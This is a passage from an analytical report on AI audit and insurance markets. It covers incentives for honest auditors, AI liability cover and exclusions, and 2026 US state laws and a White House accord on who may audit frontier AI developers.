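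Under the new scheme, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the scheme had simply attracted more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, 39% of auditors' readings under the new scheme fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

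About six months after the last audits, factories under the new scheme also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions were largest at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately, because the regulator reserved those penalties for readings far above the limit.

Increasing inspections alone had less effect. In a parallel experiment, officials increased their visits to some factories from about two to about four a year. They cited those factories for more violations, but a preliminary analysis in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), found no significant fall in pollution.

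Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, a randomly chosen auditor may invent them too.

The scheme would be fairly easy to copy for a bias test. A regulator or industry fund could assign testers to vendors at random, pay them a fixed fee and have a second tester rerun one test in five on the same version of the tool. If the second tester caught 80% of the softened reports they checked, the chance of exposure would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, above the 7.5% at which softening a report becomes unprofitable in the earlier example. If a rerun cost $10,000, the average cost of an audit would rise by $2,000.

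Pollution audits in Gujarat had two advantages over audits of most AI risks. Auditors and engineers measured the same pollutants by the same methods, whereas two competent assessors of a frontier developer might examine different things and honestly disagree. Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution, and its regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. New York City's law on hiring tools sets no pass mark, so more truthful bias audits might not change what employers do.

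### Insurers and the price of being wrong

An insurer has a stronger reason than an auditor to care whether a certificate is reliable, because the auditor keeps its fee either way. Suppose an insurer sells the CV-screening firm $5 million of cover for $80,000 a year, relying on a certificate to put the annual chance of a full loss at only 1%. It then expects $50,000 a year in claims. If the certificate is worthless and the true chance is 3%, expected claims are $150,000, and the insurer loses $70,000 a year on average.

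Insurers have sometimes used this incentive to make new technology safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recounts how American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues want AI insurers to do something similar by testing systems or requiring tests, using the scores to set prices, and pooling records of incidents. That would create demand for the expensive work that the market now undervalues. Several contributors to the paper work for insurers, brokers or AIUC, which would profit from a larger market.

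Insurance can also make companies less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can charge careless clients more, make clients pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover companies that ignore a safety standard. But critics cited by Trout have found insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

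Trout, who works at AIUC, thinks insurance has the most potential for rare catastrophes, where ordinary market pressure is weak. Companies lose customers over poor products but may lose nothing when they narrowly avoid a disaster. Trout proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, but doesn't expect such an insurer to emerge without government intervention.

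An insurer's interest is also limited to harm that leads to claims. If the CV-screening tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants and only one of them finds out and wins $50,000, the insurer pays $50,000, however much the other 999 lost, so it has little reason to demand a better bias test. An insurer whose policy has a $25 million limit also has no financial reason to distinguish between a loss of $25 million and one of $2 billion.

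Insurers also lack records of AI losses like those they use to price fire and car insurance. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only use AI rarely appear. Such companies do seem to have losses, since one in five insurance professionals in a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher said clients had already suffered them, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Even good records would soon be out of date because, as Trout and colleagues note, the length of the tasks agents can complete by themselves has been doubling about every four months.

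Many losses could also occur at once because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 vendors, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects ten claims, or $10 million. But if 250 of the vendors use the same model and a faulty update to it harms all their customers, the insurer faces $250 million in claims. Testing each vendor separately would not remove this risk.

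### What AI cover companies can buy

Until recently, most insurance for AI was unintended. Ordinary policies covered losses involving AI because they didn't exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI", according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). The Insurance Services Office, which is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001, drafts standard wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

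*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions of an AI exclusion. The first removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that typically includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work. By August, a lawyer who handles coverage disputes was seeing more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these exclusions.

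Suppose the interview assistant generates a false criminal record for an applicant and sends it to an employer. The applicant might sue the CV-screening firm for defamation. The firm's general liability policy might cover that claim, but probably not if it contains either of the first two exclusions. A discrimination claim usually falls under a different kind of policy, so the firm would have to check each of its policies.

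Some companies may not have noticed that they have lost insurance cover for AI risks. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing these risks, says that most companies have not bought AI policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that many have nevertheless lost the cover they had.

Several firms now sell cover specifically for AI:

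| Seller | What it offers | Who checks the system, or bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI | AI liability cover of up to $25 million per organisation | Insurers at Lloyd's of London back the policies |
| Chaucer and Armilla AI | The same kind of cover, alongside $10 million for cyber incidents | Rules set in advance divide each loss between the two policies |
| AIUC | A standard, audits and liability cover together | AIUC's audits feed into the price |
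| Harbor | Monitoring that blocks an agent's bad decisions, plus cover | Harbor plans to put its own money behind the remaining risk |

Armilla AI (2026) announced its $25 million limit in January and describes its cover as "all risks", a phrase that customers should compare with the policy's exclusions. If an agent leaks data, the cyber insurer may blame the AI and the AI insurer may blame poor security. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* explains that Armilla's package with Chaucer, an insurer, settles in advance which policy pays. Harbor is newer, and Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes its plans rather than a record of paid claims.

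AIUC comes closest to joining assurance with insurance. According to Fortune (2025), its prices reflect how safe a system proves to be in AIUC's audits. If AIUC passes an unsafe agent, claims should follow, which gives it a reason to be strict that an ordinary certifier lacks. But the strength of that reason depends on who pays the claims. Armilla, for example, is a coverholder, a firm that issues policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's. A coverholder can lose the insurers' support if claims are high, but until then it may earn commission on every policy it sells, much as an auditor earns a fee on every report.

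An employer that receives both a certificate and proof of insurance from the CV-screening firm should therefore ask which company would pay a claim, up to what limit and with what exclusions. It could also ask whether that company tested the tool, and whether the certificate lowered the premium. If the premium is the same with or without the certificate, the insurer probably doesn't expect certified tools to cause fewer claims.

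## Laws and rules on who may audit AI

In most places, anyone can sell an AI audit. No American state yet licenses AI auditors, whereas accountants need a licence to give an opinion on a public company's accounts. In 2026, Illinois ordered the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors, California passed two laws on auditors' conduct and qualifications, and Virginia commissioned a study of licensing. Six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Britain is trying to raise the quality of assurance without legislation.

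The table compares the American schemes that already have terms. California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state designates to assess the risks of AI systems.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | The largest frontier developers, every year | Nobody | Nobody | The six companies that signed |
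| Criteria | The law's section on safety frameworks, which includes the developer's own framework | State law, plus recognised industry standards where they exist | The IVO's methods, which it must disclose when it applies | The companies' own standards |
| Who may audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Anyone who registers and follows the independence rules | Auditors that the state designates | Not defined |
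| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Whatever the client provides, with gaps stated in the report | Not specified | Not among the December commitments |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | The auditor's details and methods | The state's criteria for IVOs | Not among the December commitments |
| Key date | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

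### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar disclosure rules for large developers, but of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The CV-screening firm is far too small to be covered, though the developer that supplies its model may well be. A well-funded laboratory with a very capable model but only $400 million in revenue would not need an audit.

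The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The audit would therefore not show an employer whether the model treats older applicants fairly.

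From 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its measures to reduce the danger, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must follow the framework, and the auditor checks whether it has.

The enacted text limits the audit to one section of the Act, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the whole Act. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore find a developer compliant even though it had failed to report an incident, unless the failure also broke the developer's framework, which has to describe how it responds to incidents.

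The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for examining controls, but there are no equivalent ones for deciding whether a frontier model is dangerous. One auditor might therefore follow the accountants' standards, while another might follow the methods of a testing laboratory like METR.

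Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The law does not specify whether fees for advice count as a financial interest. If they don't, a consultancy could design a developer's framework for $5 million and then audit the developer's compliance with it for $1 million. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them, so readers might learn about the consulting work.

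The Act gives auditors fairly strong access to documents. They may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Because the Act refers throughout to "materials", it is less clear whether an auditor could demand interviews with staff or run tests on an unreleased model. An auditor would need both the interviews and the tests to reach the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels.

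The developer must publish a summary of the report and a copy with "appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. State officials can also request the report, but the Act lets the developer redact their copy on the same grounds. The Act also exempts unredacted copies that officials hold from public-records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected the state to obtain some.

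The developer must "annually retain" an auditor from 1 January 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for completing the audit. The duty to follow a framework starts on the same day, so an auditor hired that January could confirm that the framework exists but would have to wait several months for enough records to check whether staff follow it.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A bad audit report may do more damage than the penalty by alarming customers and investors.

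### California regulates the auditors

California's AB 1405 applies to people who sell AI audits and doesn't require any company to buy one. The state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a news organisation's record of the law and its earlier drafts. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

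AB 1405 bans unregistered people only from conducting covered audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the Californian bills, describes a much broader ban in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, where it writes that unregistered people may not conduct "an AI audit". A specialist whom the CV-screening firm hires to attack its interview assistant would need to register only if the work also assessed controls required by state law.

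To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies contact details, any certifications, a list of the Californian laws under which it conducts audits, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It must also submit its operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Applicants do not have to pass an exam or show a minimum level of experience, although the agency can add requirements through regulations.

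The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the client.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
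- The team must have the skills the audit requires.

The first rule would stop the consultancy in the Illinois example from auditing the framework it had designed. But lawmakers weakened the rule on jobs, which in an earlier draft barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. Under the enacted version, an auditor could finish a lenient report, then receive and accept a job offer from the client within days.

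The audit report must list deficiencies, anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and material gaps in evidence or access. These requirements are useful, but the report goes to the client, who does not have to publish it. An employer could look up the CV-screening firm's auditor in the registry and read about the auditor's methods without learning what the auditor concluded.

Accountants must also register, but those who follow their profession's rules automatically meet the law's requirements on independence and the contents of reports. The agency refers complaints against them to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This spares accountants a second set of rules on the same subjects, and their profession can already discipline them. But the profession's general rules were not written for AI, and the AICPA's May 2026 warning to peer reviewers suggests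 that existing checks on SOC 2 work were often too light.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the second Californian law creates a more selective status. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for becoming an IVO and procedures for suspending one that loses its independence or misrepresents its work. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation, employs enough experts and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. The law sets no deadline for the first designation.

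The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are practical, but their employers would benefit from easy criteria. An IVO may charge market rates as long as its fee does not depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding, but it does not have to report what it found at particular companies.

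According to the Transparency Coalition, Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of third-party AI auditors and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027. If the commission recommends a licence with minimum qualifications and lawmakers adopt it, Virginia could reject incompetent auditors that California's registry, as enacted, would probably have to accept if their paperwork was complete.

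### What the White House accord leaves open

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on frontier AI safety. It covers internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding". Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

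The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| What each company should have | Due |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
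| A published plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent committee of the board (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are so close that the public can check within weeks whether each company has hired someone. But a company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, and, as Stan notes, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board committee could review compliance in January before the auditor has found anything.

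The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor could then point out that a standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that helps write the standard will later have to judge its own work, which AB 1405 would forbid in a covered audit.

Desai notes that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both report that they had hired an external auditor, even if one had accountants spend two weeks checking whether managers signed the right forms and the other gave a specialist laboratory three months to attack its models and monitoring systems.

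Even the auditor's task is unclear. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's statement, which refers to forming an internal team and hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring suggests continuous work, whereas an audit usually covers a fixed period and ends with a conclusion. If the auditor takes over part of the company's daily monitoring, somebody else should check whether it works.

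Desai suggests four remedies: minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work. Schellman would benefit if companies had to use accredited assessors, but the list is a reasonable test of all these schemes. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and to disclose their methods and conflicts, but it doesn't define competence. California publishes auditors' methods and restricts conflicts, and its criteria for IVOs may amount to minimum qualifications. None of the schemes sets up regular inspections of finished audits. California's agency may investigate complaints about auditors, but New York City's experience with hiring tools suggests that complaints are an unreliable way to find bad audits.

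### A possible federal replacement

Federal rules could eventually replace much of the Illinois law. A developer may comply with the Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The document must require independent audits comparable to the Act's, address catastrophic risk in a similar way and set standards for reporting serious incidents that are at least as strict. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary and leaves the audits undefined.

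Congress has not passed such a law. The FRONTIER Act is one federal proposal, but any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 would have to be reintroduced. Until federal law changes, a large developer has to prepare for the Illinois audit whether or not it signed the accord.

### Certifying people, methods or firms

The UK government's 2025 roadmap instead starts with certifying individual auditors, before audit methods or firms. Certifying each of these would give an employer different information about an audit of the CV-screening tool.

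| What an outside body approves | What the employer would learn | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The individual auditor | The auditor has relevant skills and has agreed to a code of conduct | The client allowed only two days for the audit |
| The audit method | The bias test follows a recognised procedure | The auditor applied it to last year's version |
| The audit firm | The firm has competent staff and procedures to protect its impartiality | The firm sent its least experienced team |

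Certifying individuals first makes sense in a young market, because certifying methods requires agreement on what a good method is, and accrediting firms requires a standard to assess them against. Certifying individuals also requires some agreement, at least on what an auditor should know. But an exam can cover statistics, security testing and professional ethics before experts agree on a single procedure for auditing an AI agent.

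A personal certificate can also strengthen an auditor's incentive to be honest. The owners of a small audit firm with few assets can close it after a scandal and open another. Suppose a certified auditor earns $60,000 a year more than they would in other work and expects to continue for ten years. Losing the certificate would cost them $600,000, so a 5% chance of losing it for softening a report is an expected loss of $30,000. That could outweigh a bonus for keeping the client, if someone investigates complaints and revokes certificates.

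The American laws mostly concern organisations rather than individual auditors. Under SB 813, the state will examine an applicant's staff, methods and independence, much as an accreditation body assesses a firm. AB 1405 requires a competent team but does not certify its members. Illinois lets developers judge whether their own auditors are competent, although the attorney general could argue that an audit by an unqualified firm does not satisfy the law.

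A small testing laboratory may find it cheaper to have two employees certified than to win accreditation as a firm. If accreditation is expensive, perhaps only the largest accounting firms will seek it, and some of the best technical testers work elsewhere. But a certified individual at a badly run firm may have no power to refuse an impossible deadline, so certifying people probably can't replace checks on firms for long.

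### Registration before standards

California's registry could make weak auditors look better than they are. Registered auditors must display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, and a customer could easily mistake the number for a licence. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but the law does not require advertisements to include that statement.

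If the registry accepts every auditor who completes the form, customers can't use registration to judge quality. Suppose 100 auditors register and half of them are good. A customer who picks one at random has a 50% chance of getting a good one, the same as without the registry. If the agency removes ten of the 50 bad auditors after complaints, the chance rises to 50 ÷ 90, or about 56%.

The opposite argument is that a state needs to know who the auditors are before it can write good standards for them. Officials in New York City never had a list of auditors or a complete collection of audits. California's agency will have auditors' names and operating procedures, so researchers could compare methods and find auditors who cite no recognised standard. The agency can also remove auditors who break the rules, after giving them a chance to correct the problem. Waiting for perfect standards would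 leave customers with no official place to complain.

California could avoid much of the problem because the criteria for IVOs are due a year before the registry opens, and the agency can adopt additional professional standards for registered auditors. If it uses that year to turn some of the IVO criteria into minimum requirements for all registered auditors, registration will indicate something about their quality. Otherwise the registration number will only identify the auditor, and customers would need to look for an IVO designation instead.

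### Audits as a defence in court

Lawmakers substantially changed the liability provisions of SB 813 before it was enacted. The first version to address AI would have let a developer defend itself against a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved body had certified the model. A later draft replaced this defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The enacted law contains neither provision, and an audit that follows a standard identified under it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm.

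The argument for legal protection is that developers have little reason to pay for a demanding audit if it only creates evidence against them. Employers in New York City hid bad bias audits partly for this reason. If passing a strict assessment reduced its legal risk, a developer might invest more in safety, and would know in advance what the law required.

That argument depends on the assessment being strict. Suppose a developer expects to pay $8 million a year in claims, and certification would remove all of them. The developer would save the same $8 million whichever approved certifier it used, and the most lenient would be the easiest to satisfy. Certifiers would then compete to be lenient unless the state removed the worst ones. When a certificate was wrong, the injured person would bear the cost despite having no say in choosing the certifier.

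The presumption would have been milder. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption's effect would have depended on how much evidence courts required to overcome it. Much of that evidence, such as internal test results, would be in the developer's files.

Under the enacted rule, a court can consider what the auditor examined and whether it tested the version that caused the harm. A claimant can also use an audit that found a problem the developer ignored. This is fairer to injured people than either draft, but it leaves developers with a reason to avoid frank audits. A narrower protection might help by rewarding developers for fixing faults rather than for holding a certificate. A court could disregard an auditor's finding if the developer had corrected the problem within, say, 60 days and before anyone was hurt.

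Judges will still have to examine the evidence behind an audit. Edelman's research on employment law found that courts came to accept the existence of equal-opportunity offices as evidence of fair treatment. A court could make the same mistake with a report from a state-designated independent verification organization (IVO), even though designation is not legally an endorsement of any model.

### Auditing the company's promises or the model

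Most of these schemes have auditors examine a company's procedures. Illinois auditors check whether a developer follows a framework it wrote itself, and the companies that signed the accord will set their own minimum standards. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether a system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted version refers instead to internal controls, processes or systems, a move from what other kinds of assurance call a test claim towards a control claim.

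One practical reason for this choice is that auditors know how to compare a rule with records, while experts disagree about how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Another is that a limit written into law could be out of date within months. Illinois can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so the commitments a developer publishes there are legally binding.

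A developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework forbids the release of any model that gives useful help in more than 5% of tests on biological weapons, while another's requires a committee to "consider additional safeguards" if the tests raise concerns. The first developer breaks its framework if it releases a model that scores 6%, but the second can release a model that scores 40% as long as the committee meets first. An honest auditor would report a violation only at the first developer, even though it is the safer company.

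Publication reduces this problem a little. Anyone can compare the two frameworks, and a developer in Illinois that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Customers or investors might punish a company that replaced a 5% limit with a requirement to hold a committee meeting. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Each large developer's transparency report on a new model must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though a developer could still report that they were involved very little.

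A laboratory that tests only the model could establish that it scored 4% in March, but not whether staff will hold back the next version if it scores 6%. An auditor at Brundage and colleagues' second level would cover both by rerunning some tests and checking the release decision against the results. The auditor could also say whether the framework's limits are low enough to prevent the harms it describes.

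An Illinois auditor could do much of this work if the developer agreed that it was "reasonably necessary". But the law does not require it, and the audit report's main conclusion only has to address whether the developer "substantially complied". Readers will have to check the methodology section, which the law also requires, to find out whether the auditor ran tests or only read the developer's results.
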